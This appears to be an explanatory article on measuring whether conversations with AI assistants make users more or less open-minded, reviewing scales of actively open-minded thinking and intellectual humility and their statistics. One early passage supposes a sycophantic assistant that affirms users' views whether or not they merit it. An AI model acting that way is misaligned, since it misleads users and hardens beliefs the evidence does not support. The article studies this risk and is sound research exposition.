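# Can we measure whether AI conversations make users more or less open-minded over time?

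## What does it mean to become more or less open-minded?

Open-mindedness is the willingness to take seriously ideas and evidence that conflict with one's beliefs, and to change those beliefs when the evidence calls for it. Philosophers regard it as a virtue. Psychologists treat it as a trait that varies from person to person, and have built questionnaires and tasks to measure it. Some researchers have recently begun to use these measures on people who talk with AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

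ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. Conversations about politics, health or religion could affect how these people think in different ways. An assistant can lay out the best case for a view that the user has never heard anyone defend. A sycophantic assistant, meaning one that affirms the user's views whether or not they merit it, could make the user more certain of them. An assistant might also form views for the user. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for cases in which a person adopts a belief because of an AI system's output, acts on it, and continues to hold it afterwards. All of this could happen to one person in the same week, on different topics, so the net effect is hard to guess. Measuring it requires deciding what would count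 as a change.

### Two ideas of open-mindedness

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view, weigh it fairly and revise the view when the evidence warrants it. The idea comes from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who laid its groundwork in his 1985 book *Rationality and Intelligence*. *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (Baron, 2018) describes all thinking as search and inference. People search for possible answers, for evidence that bears on them and for goals by which to judge them, then draw a conclusion from what they find. They go wrong by stopping too early, by searching only for support for the answer they already prefer, by favouring that answer when they weigh what they find, or by being more confident than their search justifies.

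Under Baron's standard, people should stop searching once they know that nothing more they find could change their decision, because searching takes time and effort. They can also hold a view with high confidence when the evidence strongly favors it.

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) includes the word "actively" because, as Baron explained in Penn Almanac's *Talk About Teaching*, people have to work against wishful thinking and against favouring their pet possibilities. Psychologists call this favouring of pet possibilities myside bias, which means judging evidence and arguments more favourably when they support one's own view. Baron describes an experiment in which Perkins and colleagues asked students to write down their thoughts on questions such as whether more money for public schools would improve teaching. Most students gave more arguments for their own side. When the experimenters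 pressed them to try harder on both sides, they found few new arguments for their own side and many for the other. The students had been able to think of the opposing arguments but had not looked for them, which is why Baron treats AOT as a disposition rather than an ability.

Intellectual humility (IH) is recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's knowledge has limits. The idea comes from virtue epistemology, a branch of philosophy that evaluates beliefs by the intellectual character of the people who hold them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* entry dates the modern movement to Ernest Sosa's work in the early 1980s. One camp in the movement counts cultivated traits such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness among the intellectual virtues. In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) described humility as "owning our limitations",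 which means noticing the gaps in what one knows and taking them seriously.

Psychologists began studying intellectual humility in the 2010s, when several groups wrote definitions and questionnaires at about the same time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry describes a continuing debate over the basic definition, but the review *Predictors and consequences of intellectual humility* (2022) identifies the ability to recognise the limits of one's beliefs and knowledge as a common element.

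AOT and IH overlap because both can lead people to revise their beliefs, and some psychologists count open-mindedness as a necessary part of humility. Philosophers tend to separate them, with good reason. IH concerns how people regard their own minds, while AOT concerns what they do with evidence. Someone can admit to knowing nothing about monetary policy and never read about it, which is humble but involves no search for evidence. A chess player can look for flaws in her own opening to win more games while remaining convinced of her own brilliance. A conversation with an assistant might therefore change one without changing the other.

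### Beliefs, states and dispositions

Suppose a woman who opposes nuclear power discusses it with an AI assistant for an hour and ends up supporting it. Her belief has changed. She may also have been unusually open-minded during that hour, asking for counterarguments and admitting what she did not know. That openness is a state, which is how a person thinks at one moment or on one topic. A disposition, or trait, is how she tends to think across situations and over months. If she handles a dispute about her father's medical care next spring exactly as she would have before, her disposition has not changed, even if her view of nuclear power changed a lot.

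The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry treats a trait as the whole distribution of a person's states. For example, a man's humility, sampled at many moments on a 7-point scale, might range from 2 to 6 and average 4. His disposition would change only if his average changed and remained different, not if one good conversation brought out a 6.

Such swings are common. The same entry cites a 2018 study by Zachry and colleagues as finding that one person's humility can vary more from moment to moment than people's averages vary from one another. The averages seem fairly stable. *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* cites work by Haggard and colleagues in which scores on a humility questionnaire held steady over five months. A questionnaire given straight after a chat may therefore measure little more than a temporary rise in humility.

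A person's disposition can also change without any change in their beliefs. The woman might learn to examine opposing arguments properly, study the case for nuclear power carefully, and still oppose nuclear power.

### Changing one's mind and being open-minded

Maria, Tom and Ruth all believe that starting school an hour later wouldn't help teenagers, and each asks an assistant about it. The assistant tells Maria about several trials in which pupils slept longer and missed fewer lessons. She asks how the researchers chose the comparison schools, finds the answer sensible and revises her view. The assistant tells Tom that later starts work, without giving any evidence, and he believes it. The next day a neighbour tells him that they don't, also without evidence, and he switches back. Ruth gets the same evidence as Maria and dismisses it, as she has dismissed everything else on the subject.

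Tom has changed his mind twice, Maria once and Ruth never, so a study that measured open-mindedness by counting changed beliefs would rate Tom highest. If the trials had been shoddy, Maria would have kept her view. That would have been open-minded, but the study would have given her the same score as Ruth.

Unlike Tom and Ruth, Maria changes her mind according to how good the evidence is. We can express this as how much a person's view shifts for good reasons minus how much it shifts for bad ones. The difference is large for Maria but near zero for Tom, who is persuaded by any reason, and for Ruth, who never changes her mind. Some tasks that psychologists use instead of questionnaires are based on this kind of comparison.

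The ordinary name for Tom's condition is gullibility, which the Foundation for Critical Thinking defines as a readiness to believe so great that people are "easily taken in by false claims and spurious ideas". Some evidence suggests that people who score high on AOT or IH are more like Maria. In *People who endorse actively open-minded thinking (AOT) are sensitive to cues*, Baron and High (2019) showed 100 adults pairs of statements that differed in unjustified confidence, such as one scientist declaring that an earthquake won't happen and another calling it unlikely. The more strongly people endorsed AOT, the more they preferred the source that expressed appropriate doubt. The correlation was 0.36 for trust in the source and 0.47 for the credibility of the statement, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*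 (2026) reports that intellectually humbler people were better at rejecting pseudoscience without becoming sceptical of everything.

These are comparisons between people who already differed. They leave open whether raising someone's score would make that person any choosier about evidence.

### Deferring to an assistant that is usually right

Sam is harder to classify. He asks an assistant most of his questions, knows from long experience that it is usually right, and adopts its answers without working through the reasons. He differs from Tom because he trusts one source and has reason to.

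*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the best case for Sam. It calls this view "AI preemptionism", which holds that a reliable system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. The argument rests on track records. Suppose the assistant gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, Sam alone would get 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the assistant will be right on 27 of those. If Sam always defers, he gets 90 right. If he sticks to his own answer in a random half of the disagreements, he gets 80.

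Lange rejects preemptionism, the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Even a very reliable authority can miss something that the user knows. A system that is nearly always right also comes to seem infallible, so the user assumes that it has already taken his reasons into account. And a user who has discarded those reasons has nothing left to check the output against. Lange instead proposes the "total evidence" view, in which the user treats the system's output as a strong reason and adds it to his own. The user still defers by default, but not when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when he has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

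In the example, these conditions are meant to pick out the 7 disagreements on which Sam is right. He would get 97 if he could find exactly those, but if he is bad at telling them apart from the others, he will do worse than if he always deferred. So a good part of the dispute is about how well users can tell when an assistant is wrong, which is a factual question. Some of Lange's objections also fit a medical image classifier, which returns only a verdict, better than they fit a chatbot that gives reasons on request, though a fluent explanation may make a wrong answer harder to doubt.

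The remaining dispute is about what open-mindedness is for. Baron holds that AOT is also a standard for judging sources, and that people may trust a source without looking for flaws themselves if they know that others have, a condition Sam could meet. Guingrich and colleagues stress that a belief is a commitment the believer must answer for, so depending on a machine matters even when the belief is true. People will judge Sam more favorably if they care more about whether his beliefs are true than about whether he exercises his own judgment. By the definition of AOT above, his deference is open-minded if he would stop deferring when given good evidence that the assistant was wrong, but observers can't tell whether he would while the assistant keeps being right.

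### Reliability, validity, random assignment and effect size

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result. One form of it is how closely people's answers to the different statements in a questionnaire agree. A statistic called Cronbach's alpha measures this, and it is close to 1 if people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others, and near 0 if the answers are unrelated. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, an experiment with 400 people, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) used a six-item humility questionnaire with an alpha of 0.86 at the start. That is good, but it still leaves a fair amount of noise in any one person's score. Mahjabin and Baten calculated that a person's score had to change by about 0.78 points on the 7-point scale before the change stood out from measurement error.

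Another form of reliability, test-retest reliability, reflects how well people keep their places relative to one another when they retake a test. If three people score 3, 4 and 5 in January and 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 in June, the test-retest correlation is exactly 1 because their order and the distances between their scores are unchanged, even though every score has risen by half a point. High test-retest reliability therefore does not rule out a change across the whole group, including one caused by AI.

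A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose 50 high scorers and 50 low scorers on an open-mindedness questionnaire each write down arguments about a disputed law, and both groups average four arguments for their own side and one for the other. The questionnaire does not predict this behaviour, even if it is perfectly reliable. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reports that questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking predict performance on many reasoning problems but not who avoids myside bias.

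Random assignment means letting chance decide who gets the treatment. For example, 200 curious people might average 5 on some scale and 200 incurious people might average 4. If they choose for themselves whether to use an assistant, and 150 of the curious and 50 of the incurious do, the users will average 4.75 and the non-users 4.25, even if the assistant has no effect. Assigning people by coin toss would put about 100 of each in both groups and nearly eliminate the gap. When Mahjabin and Baten assigned their participants at random, the two groups began within 0.03 points of each other. A comparison group also helps account for changes that would have happened without the treatment. In the same study, the treated group, which discussed humility with an AI system, rose by 0.26 points, while the control group, which discussed something unrelated with it, rose by 0.07. That leaves 0.19 points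 as the effect of the treatment.

Whether 0.19 points is a lot depends on how much people's scores differ to begin with. A standardized effect, written d or g, accounts for this by dividing the difference between groups by a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. In the survey *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, Americans averaged 3.8 on an AOT scale and the Swiss 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both countries. Dividing 0.1 by 0.5 gives 0.2 (the published figure, from unrounded averages, is 0.17). This is a small difference, and the two countries' scores overlap almost completely.

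The choice of standard deviation can greatly change the effect size. Mahjabin and Baten report a g of 0.46 for their 0.19-point effect, which matches what you get by dividing by the standard deviation of people's changes in score (about 0.4). Dividing by the standard deviation of their scores before the treatment (0.76) gives about 0.25.

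## How do the scales of actively open-minded thinking work?

AOT questionnaires are self-report scales. People rate how much they agree with a set of statements, and researchers average the ratings into a score. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used one in 1997. Researchers have revised it repeatedly since, so two studies that both report "AOT scores" may have used quite different statements.

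### From 41 statements to six

Stanovich and West wrote some of the statements themselves, such as "There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues", and took others from older questionnaires on dogmatism, openness to unfamiliar values and categorical thinking. In 1999 Stanovich's group added nine items on how firmly people hold on to their beliefs, and by 2007 the scale had 41 items. Stanovich and Toplak now call that version a "conceptual amalgam". The description fits because respondents rated statements about considering evidence against one's beliefs, but also about sorting people into friends and enemies and letting religious authorities settle moral questions.

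In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) cut the scale to the seven items they thought closest to Baron's idea, such as "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". Baron has also kept revising a short version, which has had between 8 and 11 items. *Cognitive styles and psi*, which compared researchers of psychic phenomena with sceptics and lay believers, used the 10-item version of 2020 and found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.73. The 11-item version of December 2021, set out in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, has more items about overconfidence and fewer about myside bias.

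In one revision, Baron reworded the statement that experts are willing to admit when they are uncertain. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, the survey of Americans and the Swiss, people who agreed with the original wording tended to score lower on the rest of the scale. Many of them probably took it as a question about how experts actually behave, and an open-minded person can doubt that experts admit uncertainty. The new wording begins "Genuine experts, those who are worthy of trust", and it correlates much better with the other items.

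Other researchers shortened the 41-item scale. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman (2017), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, gave the items to 2,735 Finnish volunteers and kept 17 that fell into clear groups. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, picked eight about whether evidence should change people's minds and called them AOT about evidence, or AOT-E. The scale Stanovich and Toplak recommended in 2023 has 13 items, including "Coming to decisions quickly is a sign of wisdom", where agreement lowers the score.

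The shortest form is the six-item subscale of the Four-Component Thinking Styles Questionnaire by Newton et al. (2023). An earlier poster on the project, Newton (2021), says the researchers began with 265 items from 15 scales and reduced them to 24 over eight studies with 4,014 participants. The 24 items measure four traits, including actively open-minded thinking.

| Version | Items | Cronbach's alpha |
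|---|---|---|
| Stanovich and West's 2007 scale | 41 | 0.83 in the Finnish sample |
| Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman | 17 | 0.75 in the same sample |
| Haran and colleagues | 7 | 0.61 in the same sample |
| Pennycook and colleagues, AOT-E | 8 | 0.87 among online workers, 0.72 to 0.74 in a sample matched to the US population |
| Stanovich and Toplak | 13 | 0.84, estimated from 12 of the items |

Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman prefer their 17-item scale to the seven-item scale of Haran and colleagues because it has a higher alpha and its total correlates more strongly with the 41-item score (0.91 against 0.60). That comparison is a little unfair to the shorter scale. Alpha falls when a scale gets shorter, even if the items are just as good. By the standard formula for shortening a test, seven typical items from the 41 would have an alpha of only about 0.45, so the seven that Haran and colleagues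 chose are more consistent with each other than most. A scale that shares 17 items with the original is also bound to correlate with it more strongly than one that shares seven.

### Scoring a short form

Suppose a respondent named Anna fills in the revised AOT-E, rating each of its eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Agreeing with the four statements marked R below is a sign of less open-mindedness, so the researcher reverse-scores each of them by subtracting Anna's answer from 7.

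| Statement (shortened) | Anna's answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| People should always consider new information | 6 | 6 |
| People should consider evidence against their opinions | 5 | 5 |
| It is important to keep one's opinions despite contrary evidence (R) | 2 | 5 |
| Some opinions are too important to give up, however good the opposing case (R) | 4 | 3 |
| One should ignore evidence against one's settled opinions (R) | 1 | 6 |
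| New evidence should always lead people to revise their opinions | 4 | 4 |
| Somebody could persuade me to change my mind | 5 | 5 |
| Loyalty to one's ideals matters more than open-mindedness (R) | 4 | 3 |

Anna's scores add up to 37, an average of 4.625. Pennycook and colleagues convert such averages to a scale from 0 to 100 by subtracting the lowest possible score, dividing by the range and multiplying by 100. Anna's score is then (4.625 − 1) / 5 × 100 = 72.5. Their American sample averaged 65.5 with a standard deviation of 16.5, so her score is about 0.4 standard deviations above that average.

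The reversed items keep people who agree with every statement from getting a high score. Someone who answers 5 to all eight statements gets 50, the midpoint. Not every version has this balance. Ballová Mikušková, Kohút and colleagues (2025) built a balanced version of the four-component questionnaire in *Thinking Styles (And How We Measure Them) Matter* to address limitations of the original.

### What the scores predict

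High scorers do better on many of the problems that psychologists use to study biased reasoning. In a famous one, people read about Linda, a woman who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the description makes it tempting to choose. Stanovich and Toplak report that a 30-item AOT scale correlated with all 20 parts of their test of rational thinking, and that it predicted performance on 17 of them even after accounting for cognitive ability. The individual correlations can be small. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of trick questions, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman found correlations of 0.13 for the 41-item scale and 0.22 for the seven items.

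The link to information search is closer to what Baron meant by AOT. Haran and colleagues had participants estimate and predict uncertain quantities, and measured their AOT, grit, enjoyment of thinking, and tendency to hold out for the best option. Of these, only AOT predicted how well people did. High scorers collected more information, and people who collected more information made better estimates, so the researchers also expect high scorers to make more accurate forecasts.

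High scorers also hold fewer beliefs that lack evidence. Stanovich and Toplak list correlations with superstition from −0.38 to −0.59 for their later composite scales. The correlations with conspiracy belief are weaker and less consistent, from −0.07 in one study to −0.48 in another. The AOT subscale of Newton et al. predicted misperceptions about COVID-19 much better than the Cognitive Reflection Test did.

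A person could get a low score for conspiracy belief just by trusting the authorities, so a better test includes conspiracies that really happened. Stanovich and Toplak's *Trust and Contested Beliefs* used such a test alongside the 13-item AOT scale. AOT scores correlated 0.36 with the ability to tell true conspiracies from false ones. High scorers were also less inclined to believe whatever the government claims or to see hidden forces behind events. This pattern fits Maria, who changes her mind when the evidence is good, better than it fits Tom, who believes whatever he last heard.

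### One trait or several

Averaging the items makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman tested this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. A single factor fitted their data badly, and four fitted much better. The researchers named the four Dogmatism, Fact Resistance, Liberalism and Belief Personification, and scored each so that higher means more open-minded. Scores on the Fact Resistance items, which are about changing one's mind in response to evidence, correlated −0.44 with supernatural belief and almost zero with social skills and empathy. Scores on the Liberalism items, which are about tolerance of other people, correlated 0.04 with supernatural belief and 0.29 with social skills and empathy.

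Janssen, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2020) reached a harsher conclusion in *Psychometric properties of the Actively Open-minded Thinking scale*. They gave the Dutch version to two groups of higher-education students, 930 and 509 people, and used Mokken analyses to check whether total scores rank people correctly on a trait. This requires that people with more of the trait be more likely to agree with each item, by a wide enough margin to tell them apart. None of the 41 items distinguished people well enough, and no subset of the items did either.

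In reply to the Finnish result, Stanovich and Toplak say that three of the four factors consist of items they have since dropped. The remaining factor, Fact Resistance, also accounted for most of the prediction. Based on data for 12 of its items, they expect the 13-item scale to have a single dominant factor. Bonafé-Pontes, Bastos and Pilati (2025), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking About Evidence (AOT-E) Scale*, also found a single factor for the AOT-E in separate samples of 375 Americans and 718 Brazilians, although one of the three fit statistics for the American data was poor.

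That answers the four-factor result reasonably well, but it answers Janssen and colleagues less well, since most of the later items come from the same 41. Their samples may explain part of the failure, because students in higher education could be so alike in AOT that it would be hard to separate them with any item. But *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?* also had to drop two items from the seven-item version to make a single factor fit. Those items, which are about the closest in the scale to a definition of AOT, were that people should consider evidence against their beliefs and that they should revise their beliefs in response to new evidence.

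In Newton et al.'s data, closed-minded thinking was a separate trait, correlated with AOT but not simply its opposite. An average score can hide the effects of AI use. For example, if an assistant made its users more tolerant of other people but less responsive to evidence, their score on the 41-item scale might not change.

### Religion and the word "belief"

Some studies with short AOT scales found that religious people scored far lower than others. Stanovich and Toplak cite one by Piazza and Landy that found correlations of −0.58 to −0.70 between AOT and measures of religiosity. Noise in questionnaires weakens correlations, so the true relation would have been even stronger. Taken literally, these results would mean that being religious is nearly the same as being closed-minded.

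Stanovich's group had consistently found correlations of −0.25 to −0.40, and he and Toplak traced the gap to the items on revising beliefs, which made up 24 to 30 percent of their long scales but half or more of the short ones. When a devout person reads that people should revise their beliefs in response to evidence, she may think of her belief in God, while a secular person may think of something he would happily give up, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter, so the two are answering different questions. Stanovich and Toplak admit that they didn't think of this problem when they wrote the items, perhaps because everyone who worked on them was secular.

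Replacing "opinions" with "beliefs" in the five statements that mention opinions could lower Anna's score a lot if she is devout. If she scored one or two points lower on each of them, eight points in all, her total would fall from 37 to 29 and her result from 72.5 to 52.5, even though she thinks as she did before.

Pennycook and colleagues tested the wording on 539 Americans, randomly giving half of them the "beliefs" version and half the "opinions" version. The correlation with religious belief was −0.42 for the "beliefs" version and −0.20 for the "opinions" version. The average scores were 56.7 and 65.5 respectively, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The researchers had also reworded two other items, so the change from "beliefs" to "opinions" may not explain the whole difference, and people may just be more willing to give up opinions, which can be matters of taste. Even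 so, changing a few words had about twice as large an effect on the average score, in standard deviations, as the AI dialogue on humility had in Mahjabin and Baten's experiment.

Few researchers now dispute that the old wording exaggerated the link. A correlation of roughly −0.2 to −0.3 remains, which Stanovich and Toplak think is real. They suggest that low scorers are more comfortable with ideas they absorbed through repetition in familiar surroundings.

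### What the correlation with liberalism means

In the United States, liberals score higher on AOT than conservatives, and rewording the items does not remove the difference. The survey behind *Trust and Contested Beliefs* gave the 13-item scale to 682 Americans and found a correlation of 0.356 between liberalism and AOT scores, so differences in ideology account for about 13 percent of the variation in scores. Liberals might be somewhat more open-minded, the wording might still favor them, or the scale might partly measure liberalism itself.

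Stanovich and Toplak tried to rule out the last of these by looking for views that liberals would tend to hold and high AOT scorers would tend to reject. Liberals endorsed left-wing authoritarianism more than conservatives did (correlations of about 0.3). If AOT were just liberalism, high scorers should have endorsed it too, but the correlation was −0.195. The researchers also tested dubious claims that would appeal to liberals, such as the claim that Donald Trump's campaign had staged the attempt on his life in July 2024. Liberals were more likely to believe this (0.34) and high AOT scorers less likely (−0.15). Stanovich told Dolan (2026), in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology*, that AOT "comprises the 'good' part of liberalism".

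This is good evidence that the two are different. It doesn't show that the scale is fair to conservatives, because all of the contested claims were ones that liberals would be tempted to believe. Testing that would also require a matching set of claims that tempt conservatives. Some of the other correlations could also come from people who agree with nearly everything. Eight of the 13 items are reverse-scored, so someone who answers 5 throughout gets an average of 3.15, below the midpoint of 3.5. The same person would also get high scores for paranoia or paranormal belief if those scales consist mostly of odd claims. But indiscriminate agreement can't explain all of the correlations, because it would have made the correlation between AOT and belief in the true conspiracies negative, and that correlation was slightly positive.

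AOT scores may also mean different things for Democrats and Republicans. In a later sample of 778 Americans, Pennycook and colleagues found that Democrats averaged 65.1 on the revised AOT-E and Republicans 61.2, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Scores correlated with conspiracy belief at −0.32 among Democrats but only −0.12 among Republicans, and with pro-science beliefs at 0.46 and 0.19 respectively. We might therefore learn more from a five-point rise in a Democrat's score after months with an assistant than from the same rise in a Republican's.

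### Why high scorers still favour their own side

Avoiding myside bias is central to Baron's idea of AOT, but the questionnaires hardly predict who avoids it. In one study reviewed by Stanovich and Toplak, people wrote down arguments on several issues and gave more for their own side, and high scorers did so as much as anyone else. Another found that AOT was unrelated to myside bias, both in the arguments people produced and in how they judged evidence. Kahan and Corbin found that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. A later study did not find this, and Baron has criticised the original. According to Stanovich and Toplak, most of his objections would reduce the effect to zero rather than reverse it.

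Stanovich and West's first studies did link AOT to judging arguments on their merits. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman found the same for the Dogmatism and Fact Resistance items, in a sample of only 50 people. But the studies that directly compare how people treat the two sides of an issue have mostly found no link with AOT. Stanovich and Toplak, who built much of their work on the scale, call this finding "very troubling".

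Their main explanation is that myside bias concerns convictions, which are beliefs tied to emotion and a sense of who one is. They imagine a planet where roses are always brown. A visitor would readily accept this, but would argue if the inhabitants also held that left-handed people are morally inferior. Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) helps people set aside a tempting answer to the Linda problem because, as with the brown roses, no conviction is at stake. Setting aside a conviction takes far more detachment, and people may not notice that they have one to set aside.

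Baron's account is similar. He treats agreement with the items as endorsement of a standard, which people can sincerely hold but fail to apply to issues on which they have strong commitments. On either account, AOT scores are least informative about open-mindedness on politics and social policy, where an assistant's influence would matter a great deal.

Stanovich suggests, more radically, that myside bias may depend more on the belief than on the person. People who show strong myside bias on one issue don't tend to show it on others, while some issues reliably produce more of it than others do. If so, no questionnaire about a person's general habits could predict myside bias. Failing to predict it would then not be a flaw in the scale, but part of what AOT was supposed to be would not be a disposition at all. Stanovich also doubts that myside bias is always a mistake, since someone whose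 views on a subject have mostly proved right has some reason to be suspicious of evidence against them.

### Using the scales to measure change

The alphas in the table above each come from a single sitting, so they overstate how well a scale can track one person. They don't capture how much people's answers drift from week to week, which test-retest reliability would. Even without that drift, the revised AOT-E, with a standard deviation of 16.5 and an alpha of 0.74, has a typical error in one score of 16.5 × √(1 − 0.74), or 8.4 points out of 100. The difference between two scores includes the error in each, which combine to about 12 points. Anna's score would have to change by about 23 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Averages over hundreds of people are much steadier, and a long study can estimate the drift by giving the scale twice to a control group.

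Most people already agree that they should listen to evidence, which leaves less room for their scores to rise than to fall. The online workers studied by Pennycook and colleagues averaged 69.8 out of 100, and only 19 percent scored at or below the midpoint. The average person could still gain 30 points, which is enough room for an improvement to show, but someone who starts at 95 can gain only five points and could lose far more. If an assistant made half of its users more open-minded and half less so, the losses could show up more clearly than the gains.

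A higher score isn't always better. Stanovich and Toplak think most people would reason better with more actively open-minded thinking, but somebody who never stopped reflecting would never decide anything. Even the gullible Tom could honestly agree with items saying that changing one's mind is no weakness and that people should revise their opinions.

The hardest problem for measuring change is that most of the items are about how people ought to think. Baron and Streicher (2021), in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, describe the questionnaires as measures of beliefs about good thinking. The page for Baron's 11-item version describes it as "not a measure of thinking itself", and none of its items asks what the respondent does. Two of the 13 items in Stanovich and Toplak's scale do. Researchers have tried to measure something closer to behaviour, for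 example with a situational judgment test, but the questionnaires remain the usual instrument. A user whose assistant keeps telling her to consider both sides may come to agree more strongly that people should, without ever looking for the other side herself.

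## How do the scales of intellectual humility work?

Psychologists have developed over a dozen measures of intellectual humility, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry, and they use self-report scales far more than any other kind. On these scales people mostly describe themselves, whereas on AOT questionnaires they mostly rate statements about how everyone ought to think. Self-descriptions are closer to behaviour, but people who overlook the limits of their knowledge may also overlook their lack of humility.

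### What each scale counts as humility

Mark Leary and his colleagues published one of the shortest scales, the General Intellectual Humility Scale, in 2017. People rate six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", from 1 ("not at all like me") to 5 ("very much like me"). Agreeing with any of the six raises the score, so someone who fully agrees with everything gets the maximum. The scale takes about a minute to complete, which suits experiments, including some with AI systems.

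In *The Development and Validation of the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale*, Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse (2016) wanted a broader scale. They define IH as "a non-threatening awareness of one's intellectual fallibility", and expect it to affect how people treat others as well as how they think. They started with 187 candidate statements, asked 18 experts to rate them, dropped those that confused people in pilot tests, and used factor analysis to choose 22. These cover four facets: not taking disagreement as a personal attack, being open to revising one's views ("I am willing to change my opinions on the basis of compelling reason"), respecting other people's views, and not being overconfident. For the last facet, agreeing that "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas" lowers the score.

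Alfano, Iurino and colleagues (2017), in *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, began with 52 statements drawn from competing philosophical definitions. Students' answers fell into eight groups, including one about manipulating people to get information and one about taking credit for other people's ideas. The researchers kept the four groups they considered central to humility and named each after a virtue and its opposing vice: open-mindedness (arrogance), modesty (vanity), corrigibility (fragility) and engagement (boredom). The name "open-mindedness" is a little misleading because most of that group is about being willing to learn from other people. The researchers concede that others might reasonably call it modesty.

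These three scales cover a person's views in general. *Holding specific views with humility* (Hoyle, Davisson and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Specific Intellectual Humility Scale, which covers one topic at a time. A typical statement is "I recognize that my views about gun control are based on limited evidence", and researchers can replace gun control with the topic they are studying.

In *Intellectual Humility: Validation and Comparison of Four Self-Report Scales in the German Context*, Knöchelmann, Kemmer and Cohrs (2026) gave all four scales to 698 people who resembled the German population in age, gender and education. The alphas in the table come from that sample.

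| Scale | Items | Facets | Subject | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leary's general scale | 6 | 1 | Views in general | 0.77 |
| Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse | 22 | 4 | Views in general | 0.87 (facets 0.77 to 0.87) |
| Alfano and colleagues | 22 (23 in the German version) | 4 | Views in general | 0.81 (facets 0.63 to 0.74) |
| Hoyle and colleagues | 9, or 3 in the short form | 1 | One chosen topic | 0.92 (short form 0.87) |

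The three-item form is very consistent for its length. Its alpha of 0.87 means that answers to two of its items correlate at about 0.7 on average, compared with about 0.36 for Leary's scale. One likely reason is that people have a single attitude towards a particular view, such as their view on rent caps, but not towards all of their views at once.

### How well the scales agree

In 2021, Porter and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions and scales and proposed classifying the statements by whether they concern oneself or other people, and whether they describe thoughts or observable behaviour. The four resulting categories might include accepting that I could be wrong, admitting a mistake aloud, seeing value in somebody else's opinion, and hearing that person out. Knöchelmann and colleagues report that the two 22-item scales cover all four. Leary's scale covers thoughts about oneself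 and about others, while the topic-specific scale covers only thoughts about oneself.

These categories can relate differently to well-being. *Metacognitive and Interpersonal Intellectual Humility Are Asymmetrically Associated with Well-Being* (2026) separates appreciating the limits of one's own knowledge from the interpersonal side of humility. Prinzing, the paper's author, had noticed that the reasons to expect humble people to be happier all concerned how they regard others, while the reasons to expect them to be less happy concerned doubts about their own beliefs, according to PsyPost's *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health*. A study that added the two forms together could find no link with well-being even though each form has one.

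In the German sample, scores on the two 22-item scales correlated 0.68. Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's scale correlated 0.47 with Leary's, and Alfano's only 0.37. With a correlation of 0.37, about 62 percent of the people in the top half on one scale would also be in the top half on the other, compared with 50 percent by chance. Part of this disagreement is due to measurement error. Correcting for it raises the 0.37 to 0.48, and also leaving out 54 people with unusual patterns of answers raises it to 0.65. Earlier studies had found correlations of 0.61 to 0.71 between Leary's scale and Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's. Still, two studies that measure "intellectual humility" with different scales could rank the same people rather differently.

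The topic-specific scale correlated only 0.15 to 0.31 with the general ones. That is less worrying, because a person can be humble about most things but quite sure about rent caps, and the researchers had asked people to choose a policy on which they had a clear opinion. Of the four scales, the topic-specific one also best predicted who felt less hostile towards people on the other side of that policy, after accounting for several other traits.

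Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse also compared their scale with the 41-item AOT scale and found correlations of 0.56 in 509 adults and 0.57 in 179 students, nearly as high as the correlation between two humility scales. This overlap makes sense because one of the four facets of their scale is openness to revising one's views. An assistant that raised scores on both scales might therefore have had one effect rather than two.

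### Can arrogant people report their arrogance?

Suppose Elena often notices holes in her opinions and Victor never notices any in his. Both rate how well a statement describes them, in this case that they reconsider their opinions when they meet new evidence. Elena remembers several times when she didn't, and answers 3. Victor can't think of any, and answers 5. Both answer honestly, but Victor gets the higher humility score even though Elena is humbler. In *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026) call this the "humility paradox" and suspect that the highest scorers may be the least humble.

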